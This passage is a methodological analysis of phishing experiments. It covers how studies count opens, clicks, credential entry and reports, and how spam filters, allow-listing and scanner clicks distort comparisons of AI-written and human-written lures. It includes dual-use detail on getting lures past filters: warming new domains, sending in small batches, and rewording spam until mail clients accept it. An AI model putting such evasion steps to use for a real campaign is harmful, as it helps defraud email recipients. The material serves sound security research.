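Researchers measure delivery with the mail server's log, which shows that the recipient's system accepted the message, but usually not whether it went to the inbox or the spam folder. Keeping this log raises few ethical problems because the log contains more information about the mail system than about the person.

Researchers count opens by hiding a tiny image, called a tracking pixel, in the email. When the recipient's email program fetches the image from the researchers' server, the server logs an open. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used this method on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and acknowledge that email settings can affect the count. The server misses real opens if the program blocks images, and logs false ones if the program fetches images before the recipient opens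 the email.

An open mostly reflects the sender's name and the subject line, because the recipient hasn't read the rest yet. In Bethany and colleagues' exercise, 54.7% of recipients opened a human-written job offer and 47.4% opened an AI-written one, but the click rates were 4.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Counting only opens would have made the human-written email look more effective. Under the GDPR, a log of when a recipient reads email is also personal data, so a team that doesn't need to measure opens is better off leaving out the tracking pixel that records them. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* did not record opens, and the researchers could still compare clicks.

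Clicks are easier to record, because each link can carry its own random code. With data protection safeguards in place, a researcher can log a click and send the recipient to a harmless blank page. But the log doesn't show whether the recipient believed the email or clicked out of curiosity, or whether security software opened the link automatically.

John Wilson, a threat researcher at the security company Fortra, still considers the click rate the most important measure of whether training works. In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), he argues that a single click can infect an organisation with malware even if nobody types a password. He is right that counting passwords would miss such an attack. Whether the malware then runs probably depends more on the computer's defences than on who wrote the email, so a study of malware lures could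 reasonably stop at the click. A study of password theft also needs to record whether people enter their passwords.

The next step is submitting a form, which people sometimes fill with nonsense. *Phishing in Organizations* reports 6,680 clicks and 4,885 "dangerous actions", such as submitting credentials or enabling macros (small programs inside an attached document). That is 73% of clicks, which is probably too high because the company didn't check passwords, so invented ones counted. Three of the eight emails also inflated the rate because they carried attachments. The company couldn't see who had merely opened a file, so the researchers counted one click for each dangerous action on those emails.

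A stolen password may not be enough to get into an account that also requires a login code. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* (2026) reports that criminals now have kits that capture both the code and the session token that keeps a user logged in. SpyCloud's *Phishing Attacks Surge as Employee Data Is Exposed* (2026), a security company's press release, also describes device code phishing, which abuses a genuine login process to gain access. Because this method uses no fake page, a study that counts submissions to one would not record it.

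No ethics board would let researchers cause the loss, so figures for the last step have to come from real crimes. Bethany and colleagues summarise a study in which Oest and colleagues followed real phishing campaigns from launch to compromised accounts. At least 7.42% of the people who visited the fake pages gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. Applying that share to the university's click rate of 11.5% would give about nine losses per thousand lures. The estimate is rough because the two studies involved different people and lures. It also can't be used to measure what AI adds, since it assumes that people who click on AI-written and human-written lures are equally likely to lose money.

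### Counting passwords without keeping them

Researchers avoid keeping passwords because of the legal risk and the damage a leak could do, but they can still detect in several ways that someone entered one. The simplest way is to count submitted forms and delete the text in the browser, though this also counts joke entries.

The page could filter out some joke entries by running a basic check in the browser, such as whether the entry meets the organisation's minimum password length, and sending the server only a yes or no. Sending the exact length or a scrambled copy of the password would be a mistake, because either could help someone who stole the data work out the password.

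In a more cautious design, researchers ask for the username first and reveal the test as soon as the recipient selects the password box. They never receive a password, but their count includes some people who would have stopped before entering one.

A researcher needs the organisation's help to check whether passwords are correct. The Indiana researchers had that help, but their login check required them to handle real passwords. A link can instead lead to the organisation's genuine login page, so that the researcher learns only that somebody signed in, much as in Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's auction-site study. However, an employee who carefully checks the web address will find nothing wrong, so this method probably counts people whom a fake page would not have fooled. The method more closely imitates device code phishing.

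Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether the password they entered was real, although few may answer. When Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire about motives to the 463 people who had entered data, 34 completed it. Fake entries matter less when researchers compare two lures. If one entry in ten is fake for both, the ratio between their entry rates stays the same.

### When clicks rank two lures wrongly

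Suppose a team sends 1,000 copies each of two lures. Lure A offers staff a free coffee voucher, and 100 people click. The page then asks for their work password, which seems unnecessary for a voucher, and 20 enter it. Lure B says that an expense claim needs correcting. Only 60 people click, but they expect to log in to an expenses system, and 30 enter a password.

| Lure | Clicked (share of messages sent) | Clickers who entered credentials | Entered credentials (share of messages sent) |
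|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| B | 6% | 50% | 3% |

A team that counted only clicks would warn staff about the vouchers, although the expense claim collects half as many passwords again.

Real campaigns produce the same reversal. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their research, reported eleven months of phishing exercises at a university with about 9,000 employees. The university logged opens and clicks from January to November 2023, and data entry in eight of those months. In those eight months, 28% of clicks led to data entry, but the share ranged from 7% in April to 41% in November.

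April's emails posed as messages from human resources and accounting; 10.7% of recipients clicked and 0.8% entered data. September's emails warned of suspicious activity or asked employees to verify themselves; only 4.7% clicked, but 1.6% entered data. Which month's emails were more effective therefore depends on whether researchers measure clicks or data entry.

The ranking also differed between human-written and AI-written emails. The university sent staff human-written emails in their supervisors' names in October and AI-written ones in November.

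| Email in a supervisor's name | Clicked (share of messages sent) | Entered data (share of messages sent) | Clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, October | 37.5% | 7.7% | 21% |
| AI-written, November | 22.8% | 10.0% | 44% |

The emails asked for different things, so the AI's writing may not explain the difference in results. The human-written email requested pictures for a presentation, whereas the AI-written ones requested ideas for a holiday event in a shared spreadsheet. People may have been readier to type something into the spreadsheet. Staff who entered data in October had also received training before November. The figures are therefore poor evidence about AI, though they are good evidence that clicks can be a misleading measure.

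Two versions of the AI-written email make a cleaner comparison, because they had the same topic and went out in the same month. The version that began "Hi Team" got clicks from 25.6% of recipients, and the one that used the recipient's first name got clicks from 20.1%. But the shares who entered data were almost the same, at 10.2% and 9.8%.

Personalisation had a similarly uneven effect in *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis about a simulated campaign at a professional services firm. AI-personalised emails drew more clicks and completed actions than earlier generic ones. But emails tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because too much personal detail made people suspicious.

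### When clicks are enough

Clicks give the right answer about AI if the later steps are the same in both arms of the experiment. Let c be the click rate as a share of messages sent, and e the share of clickers who enter credentials. A subscript 1 marks the group with AI and 0 the group without. Then

credential rate with AI ÷ credential rate without AI = (c₁ ÷ c₀) × (e₁ ÷ e₀)

If e₁ equals e₀, the last term is 1, and AI multiplies stolen credentials by the same factor as clicks. This is true of the ratio but not of uplift, which is a difference. If AI raises clicks from 5% to 10% and half of clickers enter a password in both arms, credential entry rises from 2.5% to 5%. Both rates double, but uplift is 5 percentage points for clicks and 2.5 for credential entry. To conclude that AI multiplies losses by the same factor, a researcher also has to assume that a stolen password is equally likely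 to lead to a loss in both arms.

Bethany and colleagues' later exercise comes close to meeting this condition. They gave GPT-4 and a professional writer the same three briefs, then lightly edited the human's emails to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. Of those who clicked, 44.3% entered data after an AI-written email and 43.7% after a human-written one. Overall, the AI-written emails had 1.11 times the click rate of the human-written ones and 1.13 times the data-entry rate.

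The ranking changed for two of the three topics, the supervisor's request and the job offer, but those gaps were small and could be due to chance. On the third topic, glasses for a solar eclipse, the AI did significantly better on both clicks and data entry. Clicks would therefore have been an adequate measure in this exercise. But the exercise compared the AI with a communications professional, so it doesn't measure what AI adds for a novice, who would also have to produce the website.

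Even if the websites are identical, e₁ and e₀ may differ because the clickers may be different people. A more convincing email may attract wary readers who would have ignored a clumsy one, and who may be more likely to leave when a page asks for a password. Comparing clicks would then exaggerate AI's effect. Because random assignment makes the two groups of recipients alike but not the clickers within them, the safest comparison is credentials entered per message sent.

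AI could also change the steps after the click. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found 413,524 AI-generated websites and classified 37,447 of them as malicious, according to Help Net Security. One imitated a cryptocurrency wallet. Suppose AI raises a novice's click rate only from 5% to 6%, but also helps him build a page on which 50% of clickers enter a password instead of 20%. The share of recipients who enter a password then rises from 1% to 3%. A study that counted only clicks would report a 20% increase, even though the number of stolen passwords had tripled.

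That example may overstate AI's advantage, because a novice can also buy a ready-made page. Criminal services sell templates, hosting and kits very cheaply, according to Help Net Security. If the comparison group could use those services, much of AI's advantage at this step might disappear. Researchers could measure that advantage by assigning emails and pages separately, so that some recipients get an AI-written email with a human-made page and others get a human-written email with an AI-made page.

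A conversation with a target is harder to buy ready-made. An employee who doubts an email may reply to ask whether it is genuine, and a novice using AI could answer fluently within seconds. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement by a training company, argues that the important question is how far a conversation got before somebody checked. It cites median click rates of 2% for phone-based simulations and 1.4% for email ones, from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Neither figure measures what happens after a target replies, and an experiment that sends one email and ignores replies can't measure it either.

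### How many clickers go further

The share of clickers who enter a password appears to vary by sector, so researchers can't reliably estimate password entries by multiplying clicks by a fixed rate. In phishing tests run for employers, the security company NCC Group found that the number of captured credentials was about half the number of clicks overall, but only a third in the health sector and nearly equal in transport, its smallest sample.

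Pistachio, a company that sells phishing training, tracks clicks, leaked credentials and reports together in *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026). According to Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the company sent 2,473,158 simulated attacks to 1,288 organisations, but drew its findings from the 648 with a complete twelve-month record, which had 123,692 users.

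Clicks and leaks both peaked after six months of training, then fell by 27% and 41% respectively by the twelve-month stage (Help Net Security, *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, 2026). Leaks per click therefore fell by about a fifth, an improvement that counting clicks alone would have missed. But the stages cover overlapping groups of people rather than the same people over time. Users also received more simulations at the six-month stage (3.5 each) than at twelve months (2.8), which may explain part of the fall.

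Construction had the highest click and leak rates of any department. Over the year, 41.3% of its users clicked at least once and 16.5% leaked credentials at least once, or about four in ten of those who clicked. Health had a comparatively low click rate but also the lowest reporting rate, at 13.2%. None of these figures compares AI-written lures with human-written ones.

The share of clickers who go further depends on the lure and the workplace, so no single figure applies everywhere. Many training campaigns don't measure it. Proofpoint's *Phish tests reveal human targeted threats evolving* reports that 60% of its customers' campaigns use "drive by" templates, in which clicking counts as failing, and 30% use templates that ask for data.

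### Reporting protects other people

A person who reports a phishing email to her security team may protect colleagues who haven't opened it yet. The outcome ladder doesn't capture this benefit because it follows one recipient at a time. Someone can also click and then report. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 6% of people who performed a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email immediately afterwards.

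Researchers usually count reports of phishing emails through a button in the email program. Reports are the least intrusive outcome to record, since people press the button to alert someone. Rozema and Davis point out that counting button presses misses people who ring the help desk instead. The count also doesn't distinguish an employee who recognised the phishing email and deleted it from one who never saw it.

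In one study, 9.6% of employees reported the simulated email. If recipients act independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of n recipients reports an identical email is 1 − (1 − 0.096)ⁿ, which is 64% for ten people and above 99.9% for a hundred. A mass campaign is therefore almost certain to produce a report, so the important measure is the time until the first one.

The median time to report was 21 minutes. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 email templates, and the report came first for nine. In those cases it typically came about half an hour before the click, which leaves a security team little time unless it can remove emails automatically. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

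The security company Sophos uses reports as its main measure for its own staff, according to its *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly*. Wilson objects that encouraging reports could overwhelm a security team with false alarms. *Phishing in Organizations* suggests that a large company can cope. Over 15 months, employees at the company it describes reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment, but software sorted most of them, and administrators had to deal with only about 1.5 a day.

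Measuring reports does not replace measuring clicks. Help Net Security notes that in Fortra's data, defence-sector employees reported close to a quarter of simulated phishing emails but also clicked on 13.0%. The ratio of reports to clicks can also mislead. Pistachio emphasises that by twelve months users reported emails nearly twice as often as they clicked, but reports had fallen 19% from their six-month peak. The ratio rose over that period only because clicks fell faster.

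Reporting also affects how to interpret a click rate. In a simulation, security staff normally leave the email in everyone's inbox after the first report, so people keep clicking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recipients eventually click, 40 of them in the first half hour. If the security team would have removed a real phishing email after 30 minutes, the simulation overstates the number of clicks by 60.

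AI could weaken the protection that early reports provide. When every recipient gets the same email, one report lets the security team find and delete the other copies. If AI writes a different email for each person, with a different sender and story, the copies are harder to match, and one report may protect no one else. Two campaigns with the same click rate could therefore differ considerably in the harm they would do. Rozema and Davis say it is unclear how useful early reports would be against spear phishing. An experiment could test this by comparing how many of the remaining lures a security team finds after the first report when the emails share a template and when each is written individually.

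## Spam filters, allow-listing and false clicks

Delivery is the first step of the outcome ladder, and in workplace studies researchers usually arrange it beforehand. They ask the organisation to allow-list their messages, which means configuring its mail system to let them past the spam and phishing filters. Attackers can't ask for this. At the university studied by Bethany and colleagues, the filters detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while 934 others got through and caused an incident. That is about 5% of the total, and the real share may be higher because neither count includes attacks that nobody noticed.

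### From the sending server to the inbox

Suppose a researcher registers a web domain and sends a lure from it to somebody's ordinary inbox, with no special arrangement.

The receiving system first checks whether the message comes from the domain it names. Google's *Email sender guidelines*, which cover personal Gmail accounts, describe three standards for this. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM is a digital signature showing that the domain's owner sent the message. DMARC requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match the one that SPF or DKIM confirmed, and specifies how the receiving system should handle mail that fails. These checks make it hard to forge a bank's own address, but a fraudster who owns a similar-looking domain can still pass them.

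Filtering also depends on the sender's reputation. Google tracks how much mail comes from each domain and server address, and how often recipients mark it as spam. It tells senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and to increase their volume slowly. A new domain has no history, so Google may limit an experiment's first few thousand messages regardless of their wording.

AI writing is most likely to matter with content filters, which examine an email's text, links and any attachments. Authentication and reputation checks depend on the sender's domain and server, so better prose doesn't help a novice pass them, although an AI system might help the novice set up the domain and server.

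Some systems also open the link to see where it leads, either before delivery or when the recipient clicks. Messages that reach the inbox or spam folder may still be removed later. Over 90 days, Bethany and colleagues' university blocked 752,087 phishing emails and removed another 40,944 after delivery. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* warns customers that Google Chrome blocks some of Microsoft's simulated phishing pages with a "Deceptive site ahead" notice, whereas Microsoft Edge does not. In a study that uses these pages, whether a recipient reaches one may therefore depend on her browser.

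### What allow-listing switches off

Researchers have good reasons to ask for allow-listing. If only 5% of lures arrived, a team would need twenty times as many recipients to get the same number of readers. A filter might also start blocking the campaign halfway through, which would make the last lure sent look the least effective.

The exemption covers more than the spam filter. According to Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations*, once an administrator registers a simulation's domain and server address, the filters take no action, the system doesn't later remove the message as spam or phishing, and the check made when someone clicks the link doesn't block it. An employee's report through the built-in button triggers no alert or investigation.

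The ideal experiment tests whether an attack works when it has to get past people's filters. With allow-listing, researchers test whether a person responds once the lure arrives. This is arguably a better test of the writing, since the quality of the attacker's server doesn't affect the result. It is also fairly realistic for the attack that Bethany and colleagues simulated, in which a criminal already controls an employee's account and writes from inside the organisation. Czybik and colleagues, however, imagined an attacker outside the university, who would have had to get through its filters.

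Researchers can have their emails allow-listed only if whoever runs the mail system agrees. Google refuses such requests from companies that send email on behalf of others, so researchers who email personal Gmail accounts cannot bypass the spam filters and may lose messages.

### When filters treat two lures differently

Allow-listing changes the ratio between the click rates of different lures, as well as the rates themselves, if filters stop a larger share of some kinds of lure than of others. A test by Heiding and colleagues suggests that they probably do. The researchers asked two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was from 0 to 100, and counted scores of 50 or more as detections. The table shows three of their nine categories.

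| Emails | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written spear phishing from the study with volunteers (51) | 15% | 100% |
| Conventional phishing (53) | 69% | 81% |
| Legitimate (18) | 11% | 0% |

GPT-4o missed most of the AI-written emails and caught most of the conventional ones. Claude caught every AI-written email but did worse on the conventional ones, so the choice of filter can determine which kind of phishing email gets through. Both models date from 2024, and neither is a commercial spam filter. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show that Claude would rarely block genuine mail.

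The effect on an experiment could be very large. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers clicked on 54% of fully AI-written lures and 12% of generic ones, a ratio of 4.5. If people clicked at those rates on the lures that reached them, and GPT-4o filtered out the shares in the table, 46% of the AI-written lures sent and 3.7% of the generic ones would get a click, a ratio of about 12. With Claude as the filter, no AI-written lures would arrive, so generic ones would have the higher click rate.

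Dividing clicks by messages delivered, to remove the filter's influence, can introduce a new error. Suppose a team sends two equally persuasive lures to 1,000 people each. Half of each group work in departments with strict filters and regular training, where 4% of people click on a lure that reaches them. The other half have looser filters, and 12% of them click. Lure A passes every filter, while lure B passes only the loose ones. The click rate per delivered message is then 8% for lure A and 12% for lure B, even though the lures are equally persuasive.

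| Lure | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of messages sent | Share of messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 8% |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 60 | 6% | 12% |

B's click rate per message delivered is 50% higher than A's, although nobody finds B more convincing. Random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 alike, but the filter then removed the more careful people from B's group. Counting clicks per message sent keeps the original groups intact and correctly shows that B is the less successful attack, but it doesn't show whether the wording or the filter is responsible. The team could test this by comparing the lures only in the departments with loose filters, where both lures reached everybody and had a 12% click rate.

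### Sent and delivered at TU Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues allow-listed their server for the study at TU Braunschweig, but delivery reports confirmed the arrival of only 89.5% of the messages, and the failures were unevenly spread.

| Lure | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of messages sent | Share of messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
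| Human-written spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| AI-written generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Human-written generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper states that its click rates are shares of messages delivered. That is true of its 3.7% for AI-written generic lures, but its headline figure of 10.0% for AI-written spear phishing is a share of messages sent, so the ratio of the two, 2.7, mixes two measures. When both rates use the same measure, AI-written spear phishing got about 3.3 times the click rate of AI-written generic lures per message sent (9.97% ÷ 3.00%) and about 2.8 times per message delivered (10.39% ÷ 3.75%).

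The paper's summary figure, a 2.74-fold increase, comes from another comparison, which uses messages delivered throughout but combines AI-written and human-written spear phishing and compares them with all the generic lures. Without the human-written emails, the increase is 2.6-fold. Personalised lures did much better in all of these calculations, so the inconsistency affects the size of the result but not its direction.

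Whether 3.3 or 2.8 is the better estimate depends on why 430 of the AI-written generic messages failed to arrive. If they went to dead addresses, nobody could click them, so messages delivered is the right denominator. If a filter blocked messages to real employees, messages sent is the better denominator for judging whether the attack works. Many of the addresses were probably dead, because the researchers had collected some from websites and guessed others by combining common names.

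Dead addresses can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers randomly divided the 3,731 employees without public information between the two generic lures, so each lure should have gone to about the same number of dead addresses. But 87.6% of the human-written messages arrived and only 78.9% of the AI-written ones, a gap far too large to be chance. Similarly, among employees with public information, 94.3% of the human-written generic messages arrived, compared with 88.0% of the AI-written generic ones and 96.0% of the AI-written spear-phishing messages. The sending domain, the time of sending or the message itself may have kept some of the AI-written generic lures from being delivered despite the exemption.

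The paper also reports that the university's spam filter and threat-management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, and treats this as evidence that such emails are hard to detect. But the researchers had put their server on the filter's allow-list so that it would flag nothing. If the allow-list covered these 3,949 emails, the result mainly shows that the allow-list worked. The emails may instead have come from a separate test without it, since 3,949 matches no total in the results and is closest to the 4,010 personalised emails whose cost the team calculated. That would make the result more informative, but it would still need a comparison with how many ordinary phishing emails the same filter caught.

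Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could have recognised their campaign by its sender names. Their system chose from only 12 invented senders for thousands of emails. A criminal who did the same might have much of the campaign blocked once the first few people reported it.

### Reaching the inbox without an exemption

Heiding and colleagues did not use allow-listing. They bought domains for the experiment, exchanged a few harmless messages with their own accounts to give the domains some history, and sent the lures in batches of ten to avoid spam filters. No filter blocked an AI-written email. Their click rates are therefore closer to the success rate of a complete attack than those from an allow-listed campaign, at least for an attacker working at this small scale.

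A criminal with 100,000 targets would be more constrained by volume limits. Heiding and colleagues estimate that he would have to keep buying new domains, which would cost about one cent per email, compared with four cents for the AI. If that is right, filters make a large campaign only slightly more expensive. The estimate assumes that mail from each new domain gets through as easily as mail from the last.

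The generic lure that served as the control began as real spam from the researchers' own inboxes, and mail clients sometimes blocked it in pilot tests because of its suspicious wording. The researchers gradually reworded it until every client they tested accepted it. Filters had also blocked several emails taken from a public phishing archive, and the researchers dropped these because they were studying people's reactions rather than filter performance.

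The 12% click rate thus describes a generic lure that had already been improved several times. The researchers had expected less than 5%. Rewording probably made the message more convincing to people as well as more likely to pass spam filters, and its mention of a university workshop suited the volunteers. If the original spam had reached only half of them and the same share of those had clicked, its click rate would have been 6% of messages sent, and AI's advantage would have been ninefold instead of 4.5-fold.

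Still, a competent spammer also rewrites a message that keeps getting blocked, so the improved version may fairly represent the phishing that people see. The right baseline depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. For a novice who would have copied an old scam word for word, the unedited spam is the better comparison.

### False opens

The tracking pixels that record opens have become much less reliable. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, its Mail app downloads images in the background by default, whether or not the person engages with the email. SendGrid's *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events* explains that senders cannot tell these downloads from real opens by people who use Apple Mail. According to Microsoft, Outlook blocks images in messages from the internet by default, so some real opens go unrecorded.

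Suppose 400 of 1,000 recipients use Apple Mail, 30% of both Apple Mail users and other recipients open the email, and 60 people click. The true click rate among people who opened the email is 20% (60 of 300). If the server logs an open for all 400 Apple Mail users and for the 180 other recipients who opened the email, it records 580 opens, and the click rate appears to be about 10%.

A researcher can't just subtract the Apple users, because the downloads may not always happen. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell tested two iPhones and disputes Apple's description of the feature. The safest course is to treat any open that comes through Apple's servers as unknown, and to calculate click rates as a share of messages sent or delivered.

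### False clicks

When security software opens a recipient's personal link to inspect it, the researcher's server records a click by the recipient. Microsoft says this can happen when an employee forwards a simulated phishing email to another mailbox, because the mail system treats the copy as ordinary mail and may open its link. An employee who forwarded the email to ask a colleague whether it was genuine could therefore be unfairly counted as having fallen for it.

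Allow-listing reduces false clicks but doesn't always eliminate them. KnowBe4's *Identify and Address False Positives*, written for customers of its phishing simulations, names incomplete allow-listing as a common cause, and some filters need a separate exemption for link checks. SoSafe, another simulation company, estimates that software generates about 8% of all clicks on its platform, with large differences between organisations. When SoSafe began removing these clicks automatically, it left older results unchanged, so a customer who compares the two periods will see click rates fall even if employees behave as before.

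False clicks distort results more when real clicks are rare. Suppose scanners at TU Braunschweig had opened the links in 0.5% of delivered messages of every kind. About 16 of the 330 clicks on AI-written spear phishing would be false, as would about 9 of the 65 on AI-written generic lures. Removing them would raise the ratio between the two click rates from 2.8 to about 3.1. The difference in percentage points would hardly change, because the scanners would have added the same amount to both rates. If scanners instead opened links mainly in clumsy messages, both the ratio and the difference would understate the advantage of well-written lures.

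Researchers can detect many false clicks from their timing and origin. Microsoft advises customers to suspect a click that comes a few seconds after delivery from an internet address that doesn't belong to Microsoft, the organisation or the user. Timing alone isn't enough, since some people open emails as soon as they arrive. Flodesk's *Understanding bot clicks and their impact on your email campaigns*, a guide for marketers, suggests attaching a second link to a punctuation mark near the end of the email. A scanner that checks every link will follow this one, which a person is unlikely to find. Flodesk admits that no method identifies every automated click.

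Checking where a click came from conflicts with the data-protection advice not to log internet addresses. The server could compare each address with a list of known scanners during the visit, store only whether it matched, and discard the address. Researchers should choose the rule for removing clicks before they see the results, apply it to every lure, and publish click rates with and without the removed clicks.

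### What researchers should report

For each kind of lure, a study should report how many messages were sent, delivered and filtered, and should separate rejected messages from those that went to quarantine or a spam folder. Much of this is easy to get. Gmail returns a code and a reason when it rejects a message, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, and an organisation's administrators can usually see what their own filters did. In an allow-listed campaign, Microsoft's system also labels the messages that used the exemption, so administrators can identify them.

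Spam complaints lower a domain's reputation, so if each kind of lure has its own domain, the domains' reputations may soon differ as much as the lures do. If all the lures share a domain and one kind goes out first, complaints about it may reduce delivery of the rest. Sending the lures in random order from the same domains avoids both problems.

Allow-listing lets lures bypass the spam filter, so researchers can run a separate test to see how many would have been blocked. They open accounts with the main email providers, ask the organisation for a few test mailboxes that still filter messages normally, and send their lures to both. Because they own or control every account, they can check the spam folders and don't deceive anyone. To distinguish a lure that reaches the inbox 90% of the time from one that reaches it 80% of the time, they would need to send about 200 messages of each kind,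 or more if many of the accounts share a filter.

Multiplying the filter test's delivery rate by the allow-listed campaign's click rate gives a rough estimate for the complete attack. If 80% of lures reach the inbox and 10% of people click, about 8% of lures sent would get a click. The estimate is rough partly because filters use each user's history. Google notes, for example, that mail from someone in the recipient's contacts is less likely to count as spam, and a new test account has no contacts. The filter test is probably more reliable for comparing two lures than for predicting how many of either would reach real people.

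## Simulated campaigns inside organisations

Researchers who want to send phishing lures to ordinary inboxes without asking each recipient usually use a campaign authorised by an employer or university. The organisation decides which lures staff may receive and what they are told beforehand, and both decisions affect the results.

### How an employer's authority replaces consent

Employers can require staff to take part in simulated phishing attacks, as they can with fire drills, and many already run such tests several times a year. A researcher who joins an existing programme adds little to what staff would experience anyway, which is the main ethical argument for including them without asking first. Czybik and colleagues use this argument to defend not seeking individual consent in their study at TU Braunschweig, where phishing tests were mandatory and the university would have sent generic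 phishing emails regardless.

The same argument can take a study outside ethics review altogether. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulated phishing campaigns that IT staff at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, ran under their own authority in 2023. The university's review board ruled that the outside researchers were not doing human-subjects research, because the data already existed and were anonymous, so they needed no waiver of consent.

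That reasoning is weaker for a study of AI phishing. If a researcher asks an employer to send AI-written lures so that she can compare them with human-written ones, the data exist only because of her request. A review board could reasonably treat her as the person running the experiment, even if the employer sends the emails.

The employer also gives permission only for itself. Asking each employee might not help much, since few people feel free to refuse a request from their manager. An elected staff council can refuse more safely and can bargain over conditions. TU Braunschweig's council gave the approval that the phishing tests required. But an employee who disagrees with the council still cannot opt out.

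### What employers ask for in return

Employers usually want to approve the lures, and they may cancel one after approving it. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) covers 96 campaigns that a German security company ran for 36 clients, and the company agreed the content of the emails with each client. The company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* cancelled a simulated "CEO fraud" email, which impersonates the chief executive, because it confused staff. Such confusion would help a real attacker, but lures that disrupt a workplace are probably the most likely to be missing from the data.

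Employers differ more in what they tell staff. The table compares TU Braunschweig and UC San Diego Health with the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, where Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues tested 10,929 employees in late 2015 (*Informing, simulating experience, or both*, 2019).

| | Dutch ministry | TU Braunschweig | UC San Diego Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff knew beforehand | General security rules, nothing about a test | That a phishing exercise was coming, but not the dates | That tests took place, but not when |
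| What people saw after clicking | A fake form asking for a password | A training page | A training page, or an error page in the control group |
| What staff heard afterwards | A full explanation the next day | A debriefing a week after the last lure | Nothing further |
| How the employer protected individuals | No record of what people typed | Clicks counted only in aggregate | Anonymous data and a promise that results would not affect employment |

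Only the ministry kept its staff unaware that they might be tested. It was also the only one of the three to measure whether people submitted a password. Researchers cannot measure this if a training page appears immediately after the click.

### The campaign at TU Braunschweig

The TU Braunschweig study covered 7,741 employees. The researchers found public information online about 4,010 of them. The AI had no information with which to personalise emails to the other 3,731, so the researchers sent each of them one of two generic lures, chosen at random. One was a human-written request to reset a password for the university's file-sharing service, modelled on an email from earlier training. The other, written by GPT-4o, was an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

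The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 4,010 people with public information to receive human-written spear phishing. They sorted the remaining 3,910 into three groups of similar size by the length of their AI-written profiles. They randomly chose 200 people from each group to receive a generic lure instead, half the human-written version and half the AI-written version. That left 3,310 people to receive AI-written spear phishing. Each employee was due to receive one lure.

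A week before the first lures, all participants received an email about the training, with links to material on recognising phishing. It told them to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links even if they suspected an exercise. The administration and staff council had insisted on this briefing, although the researchers recognised that it would make people more alert. The lures went out over two weeks, during working hours.

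The team read all the emails before sending them and removed four with inappropriate content, which they suspected the AI had hallucinated. An ethics board can't approve emails that an AI hasn't written yet, so manual review is a practical solution. At half a minute each, reading 3,310 emails would take one person nearly 28 hours, which is feasible for a university study but would be a heavy burden in a campaign of 100,000.

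Nobody could withdraw from the study, because the click data were anonymous. The staff council had insisted on anonymity so that no manager could punish an employee for clicking. Czybik and colleagues say an opt-out would have been desirable in principle, and warn other researchers not to treat their compromise as a template.

The click rates, as a share of messages delivered, were 10.4% for AI-written spear phishing, 24.2% for human-written spear phishing and about 4% for the generic lures. The headline rate of 10.0% for AI-written spear phishing is a share of messages sent.

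The human result comes from 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. Even the low end is well above the AI's rate. But one senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all the human-written emails, so the result shows that one expert beat this AI system. Another expert might have done better or worse.

### Does AI spear phishing "almost triple" the click rate?

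Czybik and colleagues state in their abstract that AI-written spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. But everyone who received spear phishing had public information online, while about 85% of the people who received generic phishing had none. If people with public information click more on any email, the comparison overstates the AI's effect.

The researchers' own detailed results show that they do click more. All figures in this table are for delivered messages.

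| Lure and recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, no public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |
| Generic, public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic, everyone | 3,653 | 144 | 3.9% |
| AI-written spear phishing, public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |

People with publicly available information were about 1.6 times as likely to click on a generic lure as people without it. The reason isn't clear. The first group may include more academics, who often get email from strangers, or the second may include more people who rarely check their work email.

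The fair comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because the researchers chose at random who among the people with public information would get a generic lure:

- compared with everyone who got a generic lure: 10.39% ÷ 3.94% = 2.6
- compared with people who also had public information: 10.39% ÷ 5.85% = 1.8

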